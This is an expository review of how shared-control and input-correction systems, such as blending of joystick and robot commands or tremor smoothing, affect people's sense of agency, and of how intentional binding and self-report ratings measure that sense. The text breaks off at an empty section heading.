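# The sense of agency when a system corrects imprecise human input

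## Corrected input and the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People have it when they reach for a cup, and usually also when they move a cursor with a mouse or a robot arm with a joystick. Because hands are imprecise and joysticks are clumsy, many such devices now change a person's command before carrying it out. Input correction is any change a system makes to a person's command so that it better serves a presumed goal. Engineers adopted it to make tasks easier, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people still feel in control of what the device does.

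People with essential tremor, a neurological disorder that makes the hands shake involuntarily, might want software to correct their input. *HAT* (2022), a study of ways to steer a mobile robot that has an arm, included a 63-year-old man with this condition who had never controlled a robot before. He used a web page and an ordinary computer mouse, and mentioned that his hand sometimes shook. Suppose software partly corrects such a user's commands. He sends the arm towards a cup, a tremor throws the command off to one side, and the software turns the arm some of the way back. The arm reaches the cup, but it has moved in a direction he did not command, and he may or may not notice.

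### How systems correct a command

The simplest correction assumes very little about what the person is trying to do. *Quantifying and attenuating pathologic tremor in virtual reality* (2018) describes software that replaced the current position of a hand-held controller with its average position over the last several frames, so that swings to the left and right cancelled out. Averaging over many frames removed all signs of tremor but made the virtual hand lag behind the real one, so the experimenters adjusted the amount of smoothing with each user. Smoothing cannot correct a steady aim in the wrong direction, because that requires an estimate of where the person wants to go.

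*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces the idea of correcting input towards a goal to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Systems that combine the person's command with their own are now usually called shared control. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on such systems from 2020 to 2024 and judged that 111 of them mainly served to improve imperfect human input. The measures they found most often were a workload questionnaire, tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. A system can do well on all of these even if its user feels little sense of agency.

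Thirty-two of the 195 papers used blending, which mixes two commands. The software predicts the goal from the person's movements so far, works out its own command for getting there, and combines the two. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write the rule in its common form:

output = α × system command + (1 − α) × user command

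Each command is an arrow with a direction and a length that represents speed. The number α is the assistance level. When α is 0, the user's command passes through unchanged, and when α is 1, the system's command replaces it.

When the system's command points straight at the target and a user command of equal length points 20° to the left, the output at α = 0.5 points halfway between them, 10° off target. At α = 0.75, the output's component toward the target is 0.75 + 0.25 × cos 20°, or about 0.985, and its sideways component is 0.25 × sin 20°, or about 0.086, so the output points about 5° off target.

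| Assistance level α | Aiming error that remains | Gap between the user's command and the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20° | 0° |
| 0.25 | about 15° | about 5° |
| 0.5 | 10° | 10° |
| 0.75 | about 5° | about 15° |
| 1 | 0° | 20° |

The two columns always add up to 20° because the output lies between the two commands. Each degree of error the system removes turns the arm one degree further from the direction the hand commanded. Collier and colleagues call this gap the disagreement angle and propose computing it while the person is steering. Their system blends only the direction. The arm moves only when the user pushes the joystick, which also sets the speed except very close to the goal.

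The same arithmetic applies when the system predicts the wrong goal. If the user aims perfectly at one cup while the software predicts another 20° to the right, then at α = 0.75 the arm heads about 15° away from the cup the user wants. The disagreement angle is the same as in the helpful case, but the arm misses. For this reason, Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on the system's confidence in its prediction. One of their formulas sets confidence at 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. If α depends on this value, the user steers alone at first and gets more help as the arm approaches the predicted goal.

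Other systems execute most commands unchanged and drop the ones they classify as mistakes. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. Each brief press turned the dot's course by 10°. When the course was within 90° of the direction to the square, the assisting program ignored presses that would have turned the dot away and executed those that turned it closer. Otherwise it executed every press. For example, if the dot was heading 30° to the left of the square, the right key turned it 10° and the left key did nothing. Most commands therefore had their normal effect and a few had none, whereas blending makes the movement differ slightly from the command throughout.

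A system can also pull towards the target. The pull may act on a cursor or robot arm, or a motorised handle may apply it to the user's hand, as in the machine-assisted reaching task of Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*. A similar method is the virtual fixture, a software guide rail that holds a movement near a set path, such as the path of a surgeon's needle. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that such methods also fit the blending formula. For a guide rail, the "system command" is the user's own movement projected onto the path, and α corresponds to the rail's stiffness. Methods that fit the same formula may still feel quite different to the user. A force on the hand is felt through skin and muscle and changes how the body moves, whereas blending a joystick command leaves the hand where it was and the correction shows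 only in what the robot does.

### The feeling and the judgement of agency

Psychologists divide the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes it as a "background buzz of control" that accompanies voluntary actions when people aren't thinking about them. The judgement of agency is the considered belief that one caused or controlled something. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, hold that people base this belief largely on the feeling but also on what they know about the situation. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, a more recent review, makes the same distinction and adds that cultural frameworks also shape the judgement.

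A person's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it. Moore gives the case of someone alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. The surprise weakens the feeling of agency, yet the person concludes "that was me", since nobody else was there. Corrected input creates many opportunities for such a mismatch. The man with the tremor might feel the arm swerve in a way that seems foreign and still judge that he moved it, because he was holding the mouse. Or the arm might move so smoothly that the movement feels entirely his own. If somebody then told him about the software, his judgement could change at once while the feeling stayed the same.

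The choice of measure matters because different measures capture the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. Researchers usually study the feeling indirectly, for instance through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. They usually study the judgement by asking for ratings, such as felt control, which is how far people report having controlled an object or outcome.

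It also matters whether the sense of agency is over one's body or the external environment. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, define it as covering both but concentrate on the environment as the part most relevant to computers. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, argue that most studies neglect this distinction and that the standard experiments address only agency over events in the environment. A person using a joystick to steer a blended robot arm might have a full sense of agency over their wrist but rather little over the robot arm.

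Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) point out in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that a person may have the sense of having initiated an action without effective control over how it unfolds. For example, at α = 1 the robot of Collier and colleagues moves only while the user works the joystick, so the user still decides when it starts and stops but no longer steers it. Someone who says "I controlled the arm" after such a trial may mean only that they started and stopped it.

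### Where the sense of agency comes from

The comparator model traces the sense of agency to the control of movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, which it uses to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares this prediction with the actual sensory feedback. If the two match, the person experiences the event as their own doing; otherwise, it seems to come from outside. Moore explains that prediction also lets the body react faster than it could if it waited for feedback before correcting its errors. The model also helps explain why people cannot tickle themselves, since the brain has already predicted the touch.

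In the 20° example, the comparator model seems to predict a weaker sense of agency, because the user pushes to the left, expects the arm to go there, and sees it go 15° to the right of that. Collier and colleagues apply the model in the same way. They suppose that users expect the executed command to match their own whatever the value of α, and that a noticeable mismatch reduces the experience of control. They add that their disagreement angle may capture only the feeling of agency, since the comparator model may not account for the judgement of agency. If the model is right, the sense of agency should fall as the assistance level rises, and reaching the cup should not affect it.

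Tremor complicates the forecast. A person who misjudges where the cup is will predict a movement in the wrong direction, so correction will violate that prediction. But if a shake enters only after the brain has made its prediction, the person has still predicted a movement towards the cup. Software that removes the shake then brings the result closer to that prediction, and under the comparator model the sense of agency should increase. The disagreement angle would still be large, because it is measured from the joystick input rather than from the movement the person intended.

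Small mismatches may also have little effect. Limerick and colleagues cite an experiment by Farrer and others in which people moved a cursor with a joystick while the experimenters bent its path. Participants attributed the movement to somebody else once the deviation exceeded 50°, far more than the 15° in the example. But people's sense of agency may weaken well before they disown a movement altogether. *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* reports an experiment that varied how much control participants had over a cursor, and each increase in control strengthened their sense of agency.

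Psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed a theory of apparent mental causation, in which people have no direct access to the processes that produce their actions. They infer that they caused something much as they infer that one billiard ball set another in motion. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain limb is about to move, and seeing it move. After a few repetitions, the reader would begin to feel that they were moving the limb. The inference requires a thought that comes shortly before the event (priority), fits the event (consistency), and is its only apparent cause (exclusivity).

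Their 1999 experiment resembles a case of input correction. A student and a confederate, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects. About every 30 seconds they stopped, and each rated how much they had intended the stop. On four trials the confederate forced the cursor onto a particular object, such as a plastic swan, and the student heard the word "swan" through headphones 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop or 1 second after it. On average, students rated the forced stops as 52% intended and the stops that the confederate left to them as 56% intended. They rated forced stops higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

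People can feel a fair degree of authorship over an action that another agent steered if it ends where they were already thinking of going. The evidence for the timing effect is weaker than the neat design suggests. The confederate often could not force the stop as planned, each time point has data from only 27 to 40 of the 51 students, and only eight students gave valid ratings at all four. The 56% rating for free stops is also low. The students apparently never felt like sole authors with two people's hands on one mouse, so the experiment compares one middling rating with another.

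Under the theory of apparent mental causation, correcting a person's input can either raise or lower their sense of agency. Wegner and Wheatley note that people who attempt a task typically picture success. When the arm reaches the cup, the result fits the prior thought, so the sense of agency should rise even if the software did most of the steering. But the software is also a rival cause, and a person who knows about it or sees it at work has a reason to give it some of the credit. The theory implies that hidden help should raise the sense of agency more than the same help openly announced. It also implies that a disagreement angle matters only when it draws the person's attention to a rival cause or makes the result fit the prior thought less well.

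Synofzik and colleagues think that each of these theories mistakes one level of the sense of agency for the whole. An inference made after the event would come too late to sort the constant stream of sensations into self-made and external ones. It would also seem to require concepts, yet crickets, which presumably have none, can distinguish their own sounds from others. The comparator model does not account for judgements of agency, which depend on beliefs and context. It also has difficulty explaining some simple experiences of agency. In a "helping hands" experiment, people stood still while another person's arms moved where their own would normally have been. When they heard an instruction before each movement, they reported a high degree of agency, although they had sent their muscles no command from which to predict the movement. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* defends the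 comparator model, disputing the interpretation of some of the evidence against it and arguing that the case of one patient, G.L., supports it.

Synofzik and colleagues propose that the sense of agency forms in two steps. First, the brain weighs several indicators of agency, including the match between prediction and feedback, and produces a feeling. The person then turns that feeling into a judgement, using background beliefs and knowledge of the situation. When a system corrects the input, the feeling and the judgement could differ for the same movement. The arm's departure from the command weakens the feeling, while the successful grasp supports the judgement, or knowledge of the software undermines it. Two experiments on the same device might then produce different results simply because one used intentional binding and the other used ratings. This would explain the conflict between the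 findings, but it is probably too simple, since Synofzik and colleagues also cite evidence that a pleasant or unpleasant outcome affects how people perceive their actions at the level of feeling.

Cue integration offers a rule for the weighing. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow it from research on perception, where people who both see and touch an object rely mostly on sight when judging its size, and shift towards touch when an experimenter blurs the image. Each cue gets a weight in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance:

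weight of a cue = (1 / its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 / variance over all cues)

Invented numbers can show how weighting cues by their reliability affects the sense of agency over corrected input. On a scale from 0 ("not me at all") to 1 ("entirely me"), suppose the poor match between command and movement gives an estimate of 0.4, and the successful grasp gives 0.9. If the match cue has a variance of 0.01 and the success cue 0.04, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.5. If the person is much less able to predict what their own hand will do, and the variance of the match cue rises to 0.16, the weights swap and the combined estimate rises to 0.8, even though the correction and the success are the same.

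Moore and Fletcher also allow for prior beliefs, so a person who has heard beforehand that the software performs most of the task starts with a lower expectation of agency. They think internal signals ordinarily carry more weight than external ones, so outcomes should matter more only when internal signals are weak. Those signals may be permanently weak for someone with a tremor, and temporarily weak for anyone using an unfamiliar joystick or a delayed display.

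In Wen and colleagues' dot-steering task, the computer can ignore wrong key presses, which brings the dot to the square sooner but means that the dot does not respond to every press. People should report less control with this help than without it if they rely mainly on the match between action and feedback, and more if they infer their control from the result. Wen and colleagues expected people to rely on the result when the match is hard to assess, as it is during a continuous stream of actions with delayed responses. A related idea is that control over goals can matter more to the sense of agency than control over movements. *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants partly controlled one of several agents competing for the same goal. According to Limerick and colleagues' summary, lower-level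 control had no influence on the sense of agency when people had control at the level of the goal.

Recent reviews such as *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* present cue integration as the theory that brings the comparator model and apparent mental causation together. Its weakness is that it is flexible enough to explain opposite results. If help lowers felt control, one can say that the match cue was the reliable one, and if help raises felt control, that the success cue was. The theory makes a prediction that could prove false only when experimenters establish the reliability of each cue in advance. Moore and Fletcher concede that the support for their view is indirect, and suggest varying the reliability of two agency cues independently, as the studies of sight and touch did.

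### Success, actual control and felt control

Whichever account is right, researchers can separately measure success, actual control and felt control in a corrected movement. Success is whether the arm reached the cup. Actual control is how far the outcome depends on the person's commands. Felt control is how much control the person reports having.

People can feel in control of something they do not control. Moore reports that most of the buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York have no effect on the lights, and that few of the people who press them notice. He also describes taxi drivers in St. Louis who threw dice harder when they needed a high number. People can also cause a movement without feeling that they did. Wegner and Wheatley discuss dowsers, who hold a forked stick and report that it dips towards water by itself. Their own wrists move the stick, but the link between wrist and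 stick is so hard to follow that they do not recognise the movement as theirs.

Actual control is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on which outcome one picks. In the blending example with a fixed target and α = 0.75, changing the command's direction by 20° changes the arm's direction by only about 5°, and at α = 1 the arm's direction does not depend on the command at all. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that blending never traps the arm in one place regardless of the user's input, apart from contrived cases such as a system that always directly opposes the user with exactly the right strength. This does not guarantee that the user has control, since an arm that drives itself to a target at α = 1 is never trapped, but the user cannot influence where it goes.

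Suppose, however, that there are two cups 50° apart, that the man's tremor throws his aim off by up to 20° either way, and that the gripper must approach within 5° of the right line to grasp a cup. Without help he often misses, so the cup he wants only weakly predicts what he ends up holding. If software steers the gripper to whichever cup is nearer to his aim, he gets the cup he wants every time, because a 20° error is never enough to bring his aim nearer to the other cup. The software removes nearly all his control over the path but gives him complete control over which cup he gets. The accounts above differ on how much of this he feels.

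Empowerment is a formal measure of the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states of the world. It depends on actual control and has no term for felt control. A machine can therefore raise a person's empowerment while that person feels less in control, and anyone who uses the measure has to decide whether to count that change in feeling as a loss.

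## How intentional binding and self-reports measure the sense of agency

Moore calls the sense of agency "phenomenologically thin", so people asked how much control they felt have to reflect on something they may hardly have noticed. Intentional binding avoids this problem because participants judge only the timing of events.

### The Libet clock

In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) reported the effect in an experiment with nine people. Each watched a hand travel round a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 ms later. Once the clock had stopped, they typed where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in a separate block of trials, when they heard the tone. In other blocks the key press or the tone occurred alone, so the experimenters could measure how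 accurately each person timed a single event.

When a tone followed the key press, participants judged the press to be 15 ms later than when no tone followed. They judged the tone to be 46 ms earlier than when they heard it alone. Together, these shifts brought the perceived times of the two events 61 ms closer, about a quarter of the real delay.

The experimenters also made participants' hands twitch by stimulating the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse, and again played a tone 250 ms later. This time the shifts reversed. People placed the twitch 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the two events seemed farther apart. A pulse over another part of the brain, which made a click but caused no movement, hardly changed the perceived interval. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects.

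In a second experiment, 12 people judged the tone to be 97 ms closer to the key press when the delay between them was 250 ms, but only 11 ms closer when it was 650 ms. When the delays came in random order, the shift at 250 ms shrank to 32 ms and the longer delays produced no binding. An assisted device may also respond late, as the tremor-smoothing software did, so a change in binding could come from the lag rather than the correction.

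*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes the clock procedure as four measurements, which each participant typically repeats about 40 times. Each error is the perceived time minus the actual time, so a negative error means that the person placed the event too early. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Block | What the participant times | Average error |
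|---|---|---|
| A key press with no tone | The key press | −5 ms |
| A key press that causes a tone | The key press | +15 ms |
| A tone with no key press | The tone | +10 ms |
| A key press that causes a tone | The tone | −15 ms |

Action binding is how much later a key press seems to happen when it causes a tone. Outcome binding is how much earlier the tone seems to happen when a key press causes it.

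action binding = 15 − (−5) = 20 ms

outcome binding = 10 − (−15) = 25 ms

total binding = 20 + 25 = 45 ms

Coyle and colleagues use the same subtractions but define the error as actual minus perceived time. Taken literally, that definition would make the binding in this example −45 ms.

The single-event blocks affect how much binding is measured. Suppose the real delay in the example is 250 ms. The participant places the key press 15 ms late and the tone 15 ms early, so the interval seems to last 220 ms, which is 30 ms too short. Without binding, the participant's errors in the single-event blocks would have made the interval seem to last 265 ms, so the binding is the difference between 265 and 220 ms, or 45 ms. *The sense of agency in near and far space* criticises studies that treat the raw error as binding, and says binding must be measured by comparing an active condition with a suitable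 baseline.

### Interval estimation and visual tasks

Interval estimation measures binding without a clock. A participant acts, an outcome follows after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and the participant estimates the delay in milliseconds. The experimenter subtracts the actual delay from each estimate, averages the errors, and compares conditions. If people underestimate the delay by 60 ms in one condition and by 20 ms in another, binding is 40 ms greater in the first.

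Coyle and colleagues consider this method less robust than the clock method, and it cannot separate action binding from outcome binding. But it needs only one measurement per condition instead of four, and participants don't have to watch a clock. They used it in their experiment on assisted pointing, where binding dropped once the computer's help passed a certain level.

Someone steering a cursor or a robot arm has to look at it, and cannot read a clock properly at the same time. Steele, Shehata and colleagues (2022), in *A Psychophysical Approach to Measure the Sense of Agency*, had this problem while developing a test for prosthesis users. Their participants moved a cursor to a target surrounded by a Libet clock. None of the three people with usable clock data showed binding, and their own movements seemed to last at least as long as replayed ones. The experimenters suspect that participants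 followed the cursor with their eyes and looked at the clock late. Data from so few people are weak evidence, but they agree with Coyle and colleagues' advice not to use the clock for tasks with a large visual part.

Steering is still hard to measure with interval estimation because both methods need a clear moment of action and a clear moment of outcome, and a continuously corrected movement has neither until it ends. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, say that for this reason binding does not fit realistic tasks such as pointing or typing. An experimenter can add a tone when the arm reaches the cup, but participants then time the tone, and their sense of agency over it may differ from their sense of agency over the arm's path.

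In a third procedure, interval reproduction, participants hold down a key, or press it twice, to copy the delay. *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) compared reproduction with estimation online, using seven delays from 200 to 2,600 ms. In the first experiment, with 136 people after exclusions, estimates differed between acting and watching at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 ms, but reproductions differed only at 200 ms. In each case, people judged intervals after their own actions to be longer, the opposite of ordinary binding. Silver and colleagues attribute this reversal to their comparison condition, because the on-screen press that people watched was instantaneous while a real finger takes time to move. That flaw does not explain why the two methods disagreed, as they did again in a second experiment with 129 people.

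A person's binding scores from the clock method and from interval estimation may not agree. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, cite work by Siebertz and Jansen that found no correlation between the two. If one study of an assisted device uses the clock and another uses interval estimation, their results could conflict because of the method alone.

### Ratings and questionnaires

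The simplest self-report is a single question with a numbered scale. Bergström and colleagues give several examples. Ebert and Wegner had people rate on a seven-point scale how much it felt as if moving a joystick had caused an object on the screen to move. Barlas and Kopp asked how much control people had felt over changes on the screen. Experimenters can ask after every trial, while the experience is fresh, but this keeps reminding participants what the study is about. They can also ask once after a block of trials, but the answer then summarizes many movements that may have felt quite different.

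Multi-item questionnaires average each person's answers to several statements, so the result depends less on how any one statement is worded. They can also separate experiences that a single question would mix. Longo and Haggard wrote separate items for agency over a virtual hand and for the sense that the hand was one's own. The same distinction would be useful for a prosthesis, which a person might control well without feeling that it belongs to their body.

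The Sense of Agency Scale (Tapal and others, 2017) has 13 statements about people's general beliefs about control over their mind, body and surroundings, for instance whether they are in full control of what they do. Researchers often adapt the items to single trials or devices. The adapted version may work well, but evidence that the original measures a stable belief doesn't show that a reworded item measures what someone felt during one reach for a cup. General and specific beliefs about control can be unrelated. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) gave 78 people a questionnaire on how far they control what happens to them in life. The scores had practically no correlation with their ratings of whether they had produced some tones (−0.005 in one task and 0.02 in another).

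### Intention, causation and memory

Buehner and Humphreys argued in 2009 that binding depends on causation rather than intention. Wiesing and Zimmermann summarise their results as showing that an intentional action produces no binding if it does not cause the later event. Buehner later found binding when the cause was a machine, which has no intentions. On this view, people perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time, and voluntary actions are just one kind of cause.

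Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to test whether binding depends on intentional action. Participants pressed a virtual button with a hand that followed their own, kept still and watched the virtual hand press it, or watched the button go down by itself. They felt the press on their finger even when only the virtual hand moved, and then estimated the delay before a tone. Binding was as strong when people watched the hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves, and weaker when the button moved alone. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the team, describes a follow-up in which people nonetheless reported more agency when they had really pressed the button. People could therefore feel a clear difference in agency while their binding stayed the same,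 which casts doubt on using binding to measure that feeling.

Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated the experiment three times, with 26 people each time, and got a different result. In this measure, a shorter estimate of the delay means more binding. The real delays were 200, 400 and 800 ms, averaging about 467 ms.

| Version of the experiment | Own press | Watched hand | Button alone |
|---|---|---|---|
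| Each delay in its own block | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Delays in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Random order, with each person's own recorded movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Every time, people estimated the delay as 32 to 64 ms shorter after a real press than after a watched one. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that Suzuki and colleagues missed this difference because estimates drift towards the average of all the delays, but presenting the delays in blocks did not measurably reduce that drift. They now think that less precise hand tracking in the original study might be responsible, but nobody can tell from their data whether it was.

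These replications are evidence against the claim that watching produces as much binding as acting. They do not show that intention causes the difference, because a person who presses also moves and feels the hand move. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments confounded intention with other possible causes of the effect. It compared voluntary movements with passive ones, in which people's hands moved without their intending it. Estimates were no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones, but both were shorter than estimates for an external event.

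Haggard and colleagues found the opposite of binding for twitches, which *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains without any reference to intention. In the model, people who take one event to have caused another perceive the interval between them as closer to the length they expect. Haggard and colleagues' participants perceived a lone twitch 83 ms late, a lone key press 6 ms late and a lone tone 15 ms late. Going by these errors, a 250 ms delay before the tone should have seemed like 259 ms after a key press and 182 ms after a twitch. If people expected an interval between those two values, the model would shorten the first and lengthen the second. The fit is imperfect, since the perceived intervals were 198 ms after a key press and 240 ms after a twitch, and moving both towards one shared value would not reverse their order. But that could be noise in a sample of nine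 people.

Recent meta-analyses give the defenders some support. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025) combined 75 published studies of action and outcome binding. Action binding was modest and was stronger when actions were more voluntary. Outcome binding was large and also depended on how voluntary the action was, but it varied with the delay, the sense through which people perceived the outcome, and whether the outcome was pleasant. Fundação Bial's *Did you know the control you feel influences your action* (2025) describes Marika Mariano and Laura Zapparoli's meta-analysis of 21 studies with more than a thousand participants. They also found that binding depends on both how people act and the consequences of their actions.

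Voluntary action usually seems to add something to binding, but critics may still be right that a particular change in binding need not reflect agency. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* notes that when experimenters have found an effect of intention, it has been rather small. A meta-analysis also cannot correct a confound that the original studies share.

Memory is another possible explanation for intentional binding. In *Sense of Agency*, Mahdinia, Lindor and colleagues (2024) had 21 people choose one of two targets, then either steer a dot to it with the arrow keys or watch the dot travel there. In one version, a tone sounded when the dot arrived and another followed 300, 500 or 700 ms later. In a second version, the tones marked the start and end of the movement. People rated their control higher when they steered, but their time estimates did not fit an agency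 account of binding in either version.

Mahdinia and colleagues point out that people always estimate an interval from memory, and that memories of a set of intervals drift towards its average. Someone who has heard delays of 300, 500 and 700 ms tends to remember the shortest as longer than it was and the longest as shorter, and an experimenter could mistake the shortening for binding. If the drift is equally strong in two conditions, it cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one condition's estimates from the other's. It biases the comparison when one condition makes the delays harder to remember, as unassisted steering might if it takes more concentration than assisted steering.

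Wiesing and Zimmermann report binding of similar size at all three delays, not just the longest, which counts somewhat against memory as the whole explanation. But the size did differ significantly between delays in two of their three experiments. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* favours another explanation, attention. Haggard and colleagues had considered attention and rejected it, partly because a known bias from attending to one event more than another was only about 12 ms.

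### Whether binding and ratings agree

Dewey and Knoblich tested whether people who show more binding also give higher agency ratings, as might be expected if both measure the sense of agency. Their 78 participants pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 ms later, then held down the space bar for as long as the delay had seemed to last. In other blocks, they reproduced the interval between two tones played by the computer. After each block of key presses, they rated how confident they were that their presses had produced the tones.

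Binding occurred at every delay, but its correlations with the ratings from the same task were only 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13, none significant. The study had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so a weak relationship could still exist. People who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.72, so the binding scores were not simply random.

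Dewey and Knoblich offer several reasons for caution. Most participants could easily tell that their key presses caused the tones, so they may have based their ratings on that knowledge and ignored any subtler feeling. The study also used interval reproduction, and Dewey and Knoblich think the clock method might have given a different result. A dissociation would also be expected if binding captures the feeling of agency and ratings capture the judgement, as in Synofzik and colleagues' two-step account. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found that the two measures diverged in a task where actions only sometimes caused outcomes, and took this as support for the distinction between feeling and judgement. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, report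 a similar divergence when a computer carries out people's instructions.

This last reply is reasonable, but if low correlations count as evidence that binding measures something separate, they can't also show that binding measures agency at all. Defenders need other evidence, such as an experiment in which a change that should affect the feeling of agency also changes binding.

In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, the same manipulations affected agency ratings and intentional binding in the same way, even though the two measures never correlated significantly across people. These findings are compatible because people differ in how they use rating scales and how well they judge time. For the same experience, one person may give a 5 and another an 8. Such differences can hide a correlation between people even if everyone's ratings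 and binding both fall when they lose control. For corrected input, how each person's ratings and binding change as assistance increases matters more than how people compare with one another.

Ratings and binding don't always agree across conditions either. In the same experiments, Dewey and Knoblich's participants gave lower agency ratings in the task with delays of up to 1,200 ms than in one where the tone always came after 50 ms (5.90 against 6.99 out of 9), yet binding grew as the delay increased. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding falls as people learn a task, whereas better performance generally goes with stronger self-reported agency. By contrast, both measures fell in *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*.

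### How ratings can mislead

Ratings at least involve asking participants about their sense of agency, but the answers can reflect something other than the control they felt. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* lists this risk together with hindsight bias, and *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* adds that asking people about agency might alter the experience. A tendency to give high ratings throughout a study has little effect on a comparison between assistance levels, but the comparison can be distorted when participants can tell which trials are assisted. A participant who knows that the software is helping might report less control because that seems the logical answer, or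 more control because the product seems to be under evaluation.

Experimenters can reduce this risk by mixing assisted and unassisted trials without announcing which is which. However, real users usually know that their device helps them, so the results may not apply to them. Experimenters can also replace ratings with a metacognitive task, which tests how well people can judge their own performance. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* used such a task to study the experience of agency without response bias.

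Participants can also mistake success for control. Bergström and colleagues first measured binding for taps on the skin, a touchpad and a button, and found the most binding for the skin. When participants then played a simple game with each, they reported more control with the skin than with the touchpad, in line with the binding result, but not more than with the button, which gave the best performance in the game. Bergström and colleagues infer that other parts of the experience affect reports of control. The result fits that explanation but does not prove it, because playing a game differs from making single taps in a clock task, and the skin's advantage might not carry over.

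Success is also pleasant, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites work in which good outcomes raised ratings of agency more consistently than they raised binding. In studies of corrected input, assistance normally raises the success rate, so higher ratings might mean only that people were pleased to hit the target. Comparing only successful trials does not fully solve this, because people aimed well in most of the unassisted successes. A better test would vary the outcome independently of assistance, for instance by moving the cup out of reach at the last moment in some trials at every assistance level.

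The wording of the question can change what people are rating. In the earlier example, software steers a robot arm most of the way towards a cup (α = 0.75). The user would probably answer yes to "Did you cause the arm to reach the cup?", since nothing would have happened without them. They would probably give a lower rating for "Did the arm move as you directed it?" and might give the highest for "Did the arm do what you wanted?" Dewey and Knoblich's question about producing tones concerns causation, while Mahdinia and colleagues asked how much in control people had felt. In the latter study, participants gave an average rating of 5.51 out of 9 even when they only watched the dot, compared with 6.30 when they steered it. The rating for watching seems high, but participants had chosen the target and the dot reached it. Perhaps they were rating their control over where the dot ended up, which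 the question allowed.

### Using the measures on corrected input

A drop in binding at a higher assistance level shows that people judged the time between action and outcome differently. To count it as a loss of agency, an experimenter has to keep the delay and sensory feedback the same and check that the help did not change attention or memory. Suzuki and colleagues also ask for evidence of an effect beyond what causation alone would produce. This is hard to provide for corrected input because the more the software steers, the less the outcome depends on the user, so a measure of perceived causation should also fall. The measure could still show whether people notice a loss of actual control, but not whether they feel it as a loss of agency.

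Binding might also miss corrections that people do notice. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) found that binding did not depend on whether an action produced the effect people had learned to predict. If the same holds for movement, software could turn an arm well away from the commanded direction without changing binding, as long as the arm responded promptly. A failure to find binding also doesn't mean that agency is absent. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found no binding at any of three delays and inferred that participants had no implicit sense of agency. But binding often fails to appear for methodological reasons, so it seems at least as likely that the test failed.

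Ratings show how much control people report at each level of assistance, which may be what a designer most wants to know. Ratings alone cannot distinguish a feeling of control that arose during the movement from a conclusion people drew when they saw the result. If assistance raises both success and reported control, success may have inflated the ratings. A fall in reported control despite greater success is harder to dismiss than a rise, because any such inflation would have made the fall look smaller.

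## Intentional-binding experiments on computer assistance

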